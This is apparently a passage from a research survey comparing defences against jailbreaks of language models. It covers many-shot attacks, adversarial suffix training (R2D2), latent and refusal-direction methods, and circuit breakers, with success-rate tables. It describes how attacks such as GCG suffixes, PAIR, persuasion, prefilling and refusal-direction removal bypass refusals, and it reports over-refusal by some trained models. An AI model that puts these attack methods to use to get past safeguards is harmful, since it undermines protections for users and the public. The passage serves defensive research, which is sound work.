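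If the odds of harmful behaviour started at one in a million and each dialogue doubled them (r = 2), they would be even after about 20 dialogues. Safety training that made the starting odds a thousand times lower would add only about ten more dialogues. Arora and colleagues fitted a version of this model to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its chat training. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back.

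Some evidence suggests that many-shot attacks work more because of the prompt's length than its content. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (word pieces). On Llama models, harmless dialogues worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless placeholder text was effective. However, their main experiments also gave the model a role instruction that encouraged harmful answers. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt came close to its maximum length.

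Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B up to 128 dialogues as earlier turns of a conversation and got a different result. Harmful dialogues made both models comply more and harmless ones made them comply less, so at these lengths the models were clearly responding to the dialogues' content. Very long prompts may also weaken refusals in some other way.

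### The power law

Anil and colleagues describe the attack's growth with a fitted law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−a) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, so the attack gets stronger as the left side falls. The number of dialogues is n. C sets the starting height of the curve, a sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that remains however many dialogues the attacker adds. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −a. This is why the two groups discuss patches in terms of an intercept and a slope or exponent.

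The left side is only a proxy for the attack success rate, because it tracks specific written answers rather than any harmful answer. But it can show an attack getting stronger while the success rate is still close to zero.

Suppose K = 0 and the attack succeeds once the left side falls to a threshold t. Solving for n gives

n = (C / t)^(1/a)

The table applies this to an invented model with t = 1. The lengths are based on about 340 tokens per dialogue, roughly the same as in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts.

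| | C | a | Dialogues needed | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 22,000 |
| Patch doubles C | 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 87,000 |
| Patch halves a | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 1.4 million |
| Patch cuts a to 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 | 1.1 billion | Over 300 billion |
| Patch cuts a to 0 | 8 | 0 | No number is enough | – |

Doubling the intercept C multiplies the number of dialogues an attack needs by 2^(1/a), which is a factor of 4 when the exponent a is 0.5 but 1,024 when a is 0.1. An attacker can easily supply four times as many dialogues if the model accepts a prompt that long. Reducing a towards zero raises the number needed beyond what an attacker can supply. A patch could also work by raising K above the threshold, which would stop the attack at any length.

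Predictions far beyond the tested lengths are uncertain. Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on seven models and found that all four fitted about equally well, so the measurements don't show that the power law is the right one.

### Training on up to ten dialogues

Anil and colleagues first tracked the curve during ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised its intercept, but neither reduced its exponent.

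They then trained on the attack itself. Their supervised training prompts contained one to ten dialogues, in every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, followed by a harmless or harmful request. The final answer was always harmless. They tested the model with up to 30 dialogues. The intercept rose during training, but the exponent stayed largely unchanged, so longer attacks still made harmful answers steadily more likely.

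Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The experiment used a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten dialogues. Changing the share of attack prompts, up to half of the total, made no qualitative difference, and K did not change noticeably either.

After enough supervised training, adding examples of good behaviour to the prompt no longer made good behaviour more likely, presumably because the model already behaved well without them. Examples of bad behaviour could still lead the model to behave badly.

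A higher intercept might be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but an attacker can lower it again by combining attacks. Anil and colleagues added the agreeable opening from Wei and colleagues to every dialogue, and harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. In the invented example, an added attack that halves C would cancel a patch that doubled it, so 64 dialogues would be enough again.

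Optimized suffixes combined less well with many-shot attacks. They had a large effect on a request with no dialogues but a much smaller one in long prompts, perhaps because a suffix loses its effect when its position changes. These experiments did not use the patched models, so it is unknown how much of the patch a combined attack would undo.

The model does not lose its ability to refuse during a long attack. When Anil and colleagues placed a written warning before and after a prompt with 205 dialogues, the success rate on the deception requests fell from 61% to 2%. Position within the prompt seems to matter a great deal. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted a single example of a refused request into attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The example lowered the success rate from 63.5% to 58% when placed at the start of the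 prompt, and to 4.2% when placed after the final request. Dai and Patel also found that the dialogues nearest the end of the prompt had the most influence.

### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing 8 to 49 dialogues in which the assistant answered harmful requests, and the correct final answer was a refusal. Others were attacks containing 8 to 65 dialogues in which the assistant insulted the user, and the correct final answer was polite and ordinary. They also included normal conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities.

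Half the attacks used invented labels for the speakers. A chat service can strip the chat template's markers from a user's message, and an attacker then has to invent substitutes. Training on both the template's markers and invented labels prepares the model for either.

They measured the slope with 0 to 48 dialogues on four datasets. Two were the sources of the training attacks, with test examples held back, and two were collections of harmful requests not used in training. The table shows how often the model gave an inappropriate answer, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the longest attacks with standard markers (48 dialogues, or 28 for the second new dataset). Using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge gave similar figures.

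| Test data | Used in training? | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | Yes | 44% | 2% | 95% |
| Insults | Yes | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | No | 29% | 1% | 97% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | No | 21% | 4% | 81% |

After training, the slope was zero or slightly positive on three of the four datasets, so adding dialogues no longer made harmful answers more likely. The slope on the remaining dataset, the first set of harmful requests, was flatter than before but still negative, even though the training attacks came from the same source.

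The patch had few side effects. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the patched model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and about as many harmful ones. It also did as well as the original on a task that required learning a rule from up to 64 examples in the prompt. That result and the polite answers after insulting dialogues make it unlikely that the model had learned to refuse every many-shot prompt. The one drawback was that the judges more often preferred the original model's answers in ordinary conversation, apparently for their style.

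### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Dialogues in training | 1–10 | 8–49 or 8–65 |
| Dialogues in tests | 1–30 | 0–48 |
| Attacks in training | All mixes of harmless and harmful dialogues | Harmful or insulting dialogues, half with invented speaker labels |
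| Context limit | Ran prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens | Stated as 8,192 tokens |
| Exponent after training | Largely unchanged | Much smaller or zero |

The clearest difference between the two studies is prompt length. Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as any in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery never went beyond the trained length. But length can't be the whole explanation. If the first patch had worked up to ten dialogues and then failed, the curve would have been flat up to that point and then dropped. Anil and colleagues instead report that its exponent hardly changed.

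Longer training examples may still be more effective, because the model has to behave well after far more bad examples. *LongSafety*, a 2024 study of safety training for long prompts, lends this some support. It found that long safety examples improved Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B more than a short version of the same data did. However, the training did not specifically target many-shot attacks.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the generalization to the examples with invented labels. They say that without those examples the model did not generalize beyond its training set, but they publish no figures for that comparison. This is the only one of these explanations supported by any direct test.

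The starting model could matter too. Larger models learn faster from their prompts, so a patch that works on a model with 8 billion parameters might fail on a bigger one. Meta had also trained its Llama 3 models against the attack before release. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report, describes fine-tuning on examples in which safe answers follow unsafe dialogues, and states that this neutralized attacks with as many as 256 dialogues. The results it reports are mainly for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was still vulnerable when Ackerman and Panickssery began, but the earlier training may have made it easier to patch. Neither study separates these effects.

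The two groups also fitted their curves differently. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes, and such a line gets flatter when a falls or when the floor K rises. Their patch may therefore have raised K rather than reduced a. Either change would help against long attacks.

### Beyond the trained length

Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that their patch would start to fail on the first set of harmful requests at about 256 dialogues, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as four times the model's limit, but Kim, Lee and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 with 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could send a prompt that long. Chen and colleagues tested the unpatched model with 256 dialogues. Running the same test on the patched model would show whether the protection extends to longer prompts. The flat slopes and the results on new datasets can't establish this.

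Newer models resist the attack better, though some more than others. Dai and Patel found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, complied at a low rate throughout, even with 128 dialogues. They suspect that OpenAI trained it against many-shot attacks, but have no confirmation. Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B complied more often as the share of harmful dialogues rose.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks with 256 dialogues succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Both rates rose as the prompts got longer. This would be expected if training had made the attack less effective overall but adding dialogues still helped it somewhat, although the developers' training data are not public.

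An attack with 256 dialogues of 340 tokens each takes up about 87,000 tokens, and Anil and colleagues mention models that accept 10 million. But an attacker may not be able to use all of that space. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models as agents on multi-step tasks, with irrelevant text added to the prompt. Once the added text reached about 100,000 tokens, their performance dropped markedly, and it soon approached zero as more was added. A very long attack could therefore overcome a model's refusals but get no useful help.

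### Beyond the family

Neither group tested its patched models on other attack families, such as encoding, suffix or persuasion attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery's new datasets changed only the harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence in the opposite direction. They tested MTSA and MUSE, two existing methods for training models against multi-turn attacks, on many-shot attacks and Crescendo. The table gives the success rates.

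| Model | Training | Many-shot | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| | MTSA | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| | MUSE | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39.5% | 48.8% |
| | MTSA | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| | MUSE | 14.5% | 18.5% |

The relative reductions are almost the same for both attacks, between 55% and 63% in every case. A general disposition to refuse would produce this pattern. But the two kinds of attack are similar in that both rely on what came earlier in the conversation, so the result doesn't show that the training would also protect against ciphers or suffixes. Some of the reduction may also come from refusing more requests of all kinds. MUSE raised Llama's over-refusal rate from 9% to 28% on one test and from 8% to 17% on another.

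The results are much less even for two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many-shot attacks succeeded about 10% of the time on both, while Crescendo succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the developers trained these models against many-shot attacks, the protection did not carry over fully to Crescendo, even though it is a closely related kind of attack. But without earlier versions to compare, it is impossible to tell how much that training lowered either success rate.

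## Adversarial training on optimized suffixes

Suffix attacks suit adversarial training because a program can keep generating new ones as the model learns. Researchers first used adversarial training on image classifiers, where they also tested whether protection against one kind of attack extends to others. They tried the same test with chat models several years later.

### The precedent from image classifiers

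Small changes to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used a standard set of small photographs to study two such changes, faint noise spread over the image and a slight rotation and shift. An ordinary classifier labelled 95.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, but none under noise and 5.9% under rotation. Training against noise raised accuracy under noise to 71%, but accuracy under rotation only reached about 9%. A classifier trained against rotation still mislabelled every image under noise.

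Training on both changes worked much better. The best classifier trained this way kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose the more damaging change for each photograph. Accuracy fell to 56% when the attacker blended weaker versions of the two.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that in a simple statistical model of the task, no classifier can do well against both noise and shifts. The model has one strong feature, which noise can't flip but a shift can misplace, and many weak features, which a shift doesn't affect but noise overwhelms. A classifier that resists one attack therefore has to rely on the features that the other attack destroys.

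Training a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks of five types on larger photographs. Training against strong elastic warping generally raised accuracy on strongly warped images and lowered accuracy against the other four types of attack.

### The training objective

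Adversarial training has the same form for images and text:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) in D of [ maximum over s in S of L(θ, x + s, y) ]

The part in brackets describes the attacker. For suffix attacks, x is a harmful request, S is the set of suffixes the attacker may add, and y is the refusal the developer wants. The loss L is high when the model is likely to comply, so the attacker maximizes it by choosing the suffix that works best against the current model. The outer part describes the developer, who adjusts the model's weights θ to minimize the average of these maximum losses over the training data D.

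If S contains only suffixes, the objective does not reward resistance to a persuasive story or a cipher. The choice of D matters too. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this kind of training searches thoroughly around each request in the data, but that the data contain too few of the ways people can word a request. They blame this gap for failures on simple rewordings, such as the past-tense requests that defeated R2D2.

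Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The usual approximation is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a suffix search that needs access to the model's weights. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how each possible substitution would change the likelihood of an agreeable opening. It then tries the most promising substitutions, keeps the best one and repeats.

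### R2D2's changing pool of suffixes

GCG is slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced R2D2, reports that it took about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters. The R2D2 training run had 500 updates with eight attacks each, so starting every search from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 hours on one processor.

They avoided this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them gradually. For each update, the program drew eight attacks from the pool, ran five steps of GCG on them against the current model, and trained the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The run took 16 hours on eight processors.

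The training combined two losses for the attacks:

away = −log(1 − P(agreeable opening | attack))

toward = −log P(refusal | attack)

The first loss is large when the model is likely to start by agreeing. It is 2.3 if the probability of the agreeable opening is 90%, and 0.01 if it is 1%. The second loss falls as a fixed refusal sentence becomes more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, helps keep the model useful.

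### Results attack by attack

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model with much the same code. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests, as measured by HarmBench's classifiers.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Suffixes* | | | |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| GCG, optimized on other models | 61.1% | 0% | 100% |
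| AutoPrompt, an older search | 60.5% | 5.5% | 91% |
| GBDA, another search | 62.8% | 0.2% | Over 99% |
| *Natural language* | | | |
| Requests written by a model without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% | 88% |
| Human-written jailbreak templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such templates | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Requests written by a model with feedback | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
| Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
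| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |
| *No attack* | | | |
| Plain request | About 65% | 14.2% | 78% |

In PAIR and TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers, and TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once. R2D2 gave almost no protection against TAP. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include several different attacks to produce robustness that generalizes.

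The suffix results look better than they are because Zephyr is a weak baseline. Its developers trained it to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It complied with about 65% of these requests when they were asked plainly, and GCG raised that by less than five percentage points. Much of R2D2's improvement could therefore come from learning to refuse at all, which training on plain requests might also have achieved. The study didn't train a third model from the same base on the same requests without suffixes, so it can't show how much the suffixes contributed. The weak baseline also makes the PAIR and TAP results look worse for suffix training, since even learning to refuse plain requests did little to stop those attacks.

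Llama 2 13B has almost the opposite strengths to R2D2. Meta trained it over several rounds on attacks written by people. GCG succeeded on it 30% of the time, over five times as often as on R2D2, but PAIR succeeded only 15% of the time, TAP 14.2% and persuasion 3.3%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that each is strongest against attacks like those it was trained on.

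### A second test of R2D2

*MixAT* (2025), which proposes a different training method, retested R2D2 and also trained a version of Zephyr on persuasion attacks alone, so protection can be compared in both directions. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 requests, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Trained on suffixes (R2D2) | Trained on persuasion |
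|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85.0% | 0% | 55.0% |
| Persuasion | 87.5% | 65.0% | 2.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100% | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| TAP | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Plain request | 85.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% |

Each patch nearly eliminated the attack it targeted but gave far less protection against the other family. Suffix training cut the success of persuasion attacks by 26%, the same relative reduction as in HarmBench, although the success rates are much higher here. Persuasion training cut the success of GCG by 35%.

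The PAIR and TAP results contradict HarmBench, where R2D2 barely reduced the success of these attacks. Here R2D2 reduced their success by 92% and 82%. Both attacks depend on which language model rewrites the prompts and how many attempts it gets, so a weaker attacker could explain the gap. A difference in prompt format could also explain it.

R2D2 also refuses many harmless requests. On two tests of whether a model answers such requests, it scored 30% and 33.6%, compared with 100% and 98.8% for Zephyr and 97.5% and 94% for the persuasion-trained model. Mazeika and colleagues had checked R2D2's usefulness with a general conversation test, on which it scored 6.0 out of 10 against 6.5 for a comparable model, but that test evidently didn't detect the over-refusal. Some of R2D2's apparent resistance to unfamiliar attacks must come from over-refusal. Even so, persuasion succeeded 65% of the time,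 which is a particularly clear failure of generalization.

### Model size

R2D2 exists in only one size, and a larger model might learn something more general from the same attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examined this with language models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers mostly used classifiers, such as spam filters, because the smallest models can't hold a conversation. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify text it had previously classified correctly.

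Each round of training added 200 new GCG attacks to a growing pool and used a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power.

Howe and colleagues then tried BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. It lost effectiveness roughly in proportion to GCG on models of all sizes. They also ran GCG with its string earlier in the prompt. Large models kept most of their protection when the string came 90% of the way through, but some small ones stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the start, though they ran that test only once.

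Larger models did better when the attack changed a little, but even the largest failed when the same search placed its string at the other end of the prompt. These models were classifiers, which don't refuse requests and so had no refusal behavior to generalize. A large chat model might do better.

Attackers also gained more than defenders from extra computing power. At every model size studied, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled the computing power they used. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think the defender could eventually have the advantage.

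### Short suffixes and long ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more computation to find, so a developer would like to train on short ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on short suffixes also protects against long ones. They trained five open chat models against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes was enough to cut attack success by at least 30% at every length tested. It took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with about 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

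Their theory predicts how the required training length grows. It gives an upper limit on the model's error, and the part that depends on suffix length is proportional to

(M_test)² / (M_train)⁴

where M_test is the length of the attack and M_train the length used in training. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this term the same. The training length therefore only has to grow with the square root of the attack length.

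The proof is about a much simpler system than a chat model, with nothing that corresponds to a harmful request or a refusal. It assumes a single-layer transformer with linear attention that predicts a number by linear regression on examples in its prompt. The "suffix" consists of extra examples that the attacker can alter by a limited amount. The theorem also assumes a particular starting state, unlimited training time and suffixes that are not too long compared with the rest of the prompt. Training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case error because the error itself was too hard to analyse.

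The evidence for chat models therefore comes from the experiments. Across the 48 combinations of training and attack suffix length, GCG's success rate on each model correlated strongly (above 0.7) with √M_test / M_train. This correlation shows that longer attack suffixes are more effective and that training on longer suffixes gives more protection, but other formulas that rise with attack length and fall with training length might fit equally well.

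Fu and colleagues also tested the trained models against four other suffix searches. Two of them almost never worked. Against BEAST and the remaining search, the link with length appeared only on some models. They suggest this may be because training on one attack does not generalize well. They also tested two of the models against two attacks that don't use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception. DeepInception places the request in a fixed fictional story. The table shows the success rates by the length of the training suffixes.

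| Attack | Model | No suffix training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suffix training cut PAIR's success by a third to a half in the Vicuna runs shown and by around two thirds on Qwen, which is better transfer than R2D2 showed in HarmBench. Training on longer suffixes gave no further protection against PAIR, although it did help against suffix attacks. The protection against PAIR therefore seems to come from something that training on the shortest suffixes already provides, perhaps just practice at refusing.

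### What the models learned to refuse

The protection extends beyond suffixes found by GCG. R2D2 also resisted AutoPrompt and GBDA, and the models in the other two studies resisted at least some suffixes found by different programs.

There is good evidence that R2D2 learned to react to the strings themselves. A hundred of HarmBench's requests refer to an accompanying text, such as a profile of a person to be deceived. R2D2 complied with 48% of these when Mazeika and colleagues asked them plainly, but with none when they added suffixes optimized on other models. Zephyr complied with 82% of the same prompts with the suffixes included, so the suffixes had not made the requests unreadable. R2D2 probably treats a strange string as a reason to refuse, which could be tested directly by adding such strings to harmless requests.

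R2D2 also learned to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Human-written templates and AutoDAN generally leave the request intact and surround it with other text. Suffix training cut their success by 79% and 77%, nearly the same as the 78% cut in compliance with plain requests. DeepInception also keeps the request intact, and it stopped working in Fu and colleagues' tests. PAIR, TAP and persuasion attacks reword the request, and suffix training cut their success by 9% to 26% in HarmBench. This pattern suggests that the models recognized harmful wording more than harmful intent. There are exceptions, notably the low success rates of PAIR and TAP in *MixAT*.

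A more general defence may still be possible, because different attacks seem to exploit a common weakness. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that GCG, persuasion and four other attacks all weaken the same "refusal direction" in a model's internal activations, whose removal sharply reduces refusals. Training that protected this mechanism could in principle help against all six attacks, but R2D2's uneven results give little sign that suffix training protects it.

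Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested encoding or many-shot attacks. Encoded requests would be especially informative because they look strange but contain no plainly harmful words. A model that had learned to refuse strange strings might refuse them, along with harmless requests in the same code, while one that had learned to refuse harmful wording would probably answer them if it could decode them.

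## Training that does not depend on a known attack prompt

R2D2 was trained on adversarial suffixes and remained weak against attacks that reword the request. Developers could add examples of other kinds of attack to the training data, but only kinds they already know about. Several groups have therefore developed training that doesn't use jailbreak prompts.

Training without a known attack prompt starts from evidence that very different attacks weaken the same refusal direction, by up to 83% in Coalson and Hong's tests. If this is how the attacks work, a developer can weaken that direction inside the model and train the model to refuse anyway. Another option is to train the model not to give the harmful answer, since attackers may use a suffix or a role-play to get the same instructions.

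These methods use plain harmful requests as training data, so most of the attacks in the tests come from families not seen in training. However, some studies also tested a method on the same failure that was included in its training.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which the model's layers then transform into activations. Searching for an attack suffix is slow because text can only change by whole tokens. Embeddings and activations can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient shows which small change would do the most damage.

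Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations in the layers that follow. In simplified form, both have the same objective:

maximize over θ: average over x of [ minimum over δ of ( log P(refusal | x, δ) − log P(compliance | x, δ) ) ]

Here x is a harmful request, θ is the model's weights, and δ is a perturbation of limited size. At each training step, the program uses the gradient to find a δ that makes compliance likely. It then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite δ.

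This takes much less computation than suffix training. For each update of the weights, R2D2 runs the model 2,566 times and computes gradients six times, while CAT and LAT run the model 11 times and compute gradients 11 times, according to *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025).

Users cannot send the perturbation δ to a chat model, because they type words and each token has a fixed embedding. CAT and LAT therefore rely on the assumption that a model that withstands small perturbations will also withstand the changes a real jailbreak makes to its activations. A long role-play might change those activations in ways that no small perturbation of a plain request would.

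### Removing the refusal direction

ReFAT, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, replaces the search for δ with a fixed recipe. Every four training steps, the program runs the model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The difference is the current refusal direction. While the model processes a harmful request, the program removes this direction from the activations some of the time:

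h′ = h − (h · r) r

where h is the activation and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Training then makes a refusal more likely despite the removal. Harmless requests keep their normal activations and helpful answers, and nothing is removed once training is over.

Yu and colleagues tested whether removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation by comparing it with 99 random ones. Directions taken from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of the random perturbations. This is a weak test, because a random change in a space with thousands of dimensions seldom has any particular effect. Perturbations found by a search, as in LAT, would have been a stronger comparison.

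The table shows results for Mistral-7B, averaged over three automated judges. The over-refusal figures come from 100 harmless requests that sound harmful. "Plain refusals" means training on the same harmful requests as ReFAT, with no perturbation.

| | No training | Plain refusals | R2D2's method | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 22.7% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| AutoDAN | 77.4% | 50.1% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
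| Human-written templates | 72.9% | 15.3% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 39.5% | 45.7% | 21.8% |
| Over-refusal | 7.6% | 11.6% | 20.0% | 16.4% | 11.6% |

Of the four attacks, R2D2 trained only on GCG, and the other methods trained on none. The plain-refusal column is the control that Mazeika and colleagues lacked when they introduced R2D2. R2D2 did far better than training on plain refusals against GCG and AutoDAN, but hardly better against PAIR and slightly worse against human-written templates. Much of its apparent generalization to PAIR and the templates may therefore have come from practice at refusing.

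After ReFAT, PAIR attacks succeeded half as often as after training on plain refusals, and over-refusal did not increase. The reduction was even larger on Llama-3 8B and Gemma-7B. On Gemma-7B, however, human-written jailbreak templates succeeded 9.9% of the time after either kind of training.

GCG still worked on ReFAT models in some cases. In the examples that Yu and colleagues print, the suffix had pushed the model into answering in Italian or in slang. They had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using a more varied set.

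These results need independent confirmation. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

### Refusing partway through an answer

Safety training mostly affects how an answer begins, and prefilling exploits this weakness. Yuan and colleagues found that refusals typically begin within the first 20 tokens, so a prompt that suppresses refusal there has a good chance of success. Their method, DeRTa (decoupled refusal training), published in 2025, trains a model to switch to a refusal at any point in its answer.

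Qi and colleagues published a related method, also in 2025. Each training example contains a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. We can call this "recovery training" because the model learns to recover after starting a harmful answer.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested recovery training on Llama-3 8B in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). Prefilling succeeded 86.8% of the time on the original model, 82.7% after training on plain refusals and 3% after recovery training. But recovery training uses examples of this same failure, so the result shows only that the protection carries over to new requests.

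The trained model resisted new attacks much less well. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, still succeeded 46.7% of the time. GCG succeeded 50% of the time, which was twice its rate on the original model but lower than the 62% after training on plain refusals.

Xie and colleagues then combined recovery training with removal of the refusal direction in a method called DeepRefusal. Unlike ReFAT, it computes the direction only once, before training. At each step, it selects each layer with probability one half, then each token position within the selected layers with probability one half, and removes the direction there, which affects a quarter of the positions on average. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

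Neither part was enough by itself. The table shows success rates on Llama-3 8B.

| Attack | Recovery training only | Direction removal only | Both (DeepRefusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| CodeAttack | 46.7% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Prefilling | 3.0% | 83.7% | 0.4% |

Removing the refusal direction during training gave almost no protection against prefilling, even though it was supposed to simulate jailbreaks in general. The two parts together protected far better against GCG than either part alone, although neither part's training data included GCG. Training may therefore have to simulate several kinds of internal failure to protect well against new attacks.

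Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. Attacks that removed this direction from the resulting model succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for standard DeepRefusal. Yu and colleagues reported about 10% for the same kind of attack on their ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B. The two studies' training also differed in other ways, but the gap between their results is another reason to replicate ReFAT.

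### Acting on the harmful answer

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the internal states that lead to a harmful answer rather than training the model to refuse. The model then can't continue the answer properly and often produces nonsense. In principle, it doesn't matter which prompt started the answer, because the training targets those internal states.

Xie and colleagues compared circuit breakers with LAT and DeepRefusal on Llama-3 8B. The last attack in the table requires the ability to edit the model's activations.

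| | No training | Circuit breakers | LAT | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 24.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Prefilling | 86.8% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| CodeAttack | 87.1% | 45.7% | 49.2% | 0.2% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 92.5% | 1.2% | 91.0% | 0.2% |

CodeAttack succeeded almost half the time against two defences that had stopped nearly all GCG and prefilling attacks. DeepRefusal's apparent success against CodeAttack did not extend to Mistral-7B, where it let through 73.5% of the attacks, compared with 15.4% for circuit breakers. So far, how well a method protects against CodeAttack depends heavily on the model.

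DeepRefusal generalized to other languages. On Llama-3 8B, it cut the success rate of harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam from 20–29% to below 1%, with no special training data for those languages.

Circuit breakers had the lowest over-refusal rate of the trained Llama-3 models, at 16.5%, compared with 28.5% for LAT and 29% for DeepRefusal. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to circuit breakers suppressing harmful answers without always refusing. They also report a large drop on a school mathematics test, from 75% to 43%. The 43% figure is doubtful because they report the same scores, to two decimal places, for the Llama-3 and Mistral models with circuit breakers on both this test and a general-knowledge test. One model's pair of scores may be a copying error.

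Unlearning tries to remove the harmful knowledge itself. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2025) argues that different jailbreaks produce very different prompts but mostly similar answers, which draw on the same knowledge. A model that no longer has the knowledge can't reveal it, however the attacker asks.

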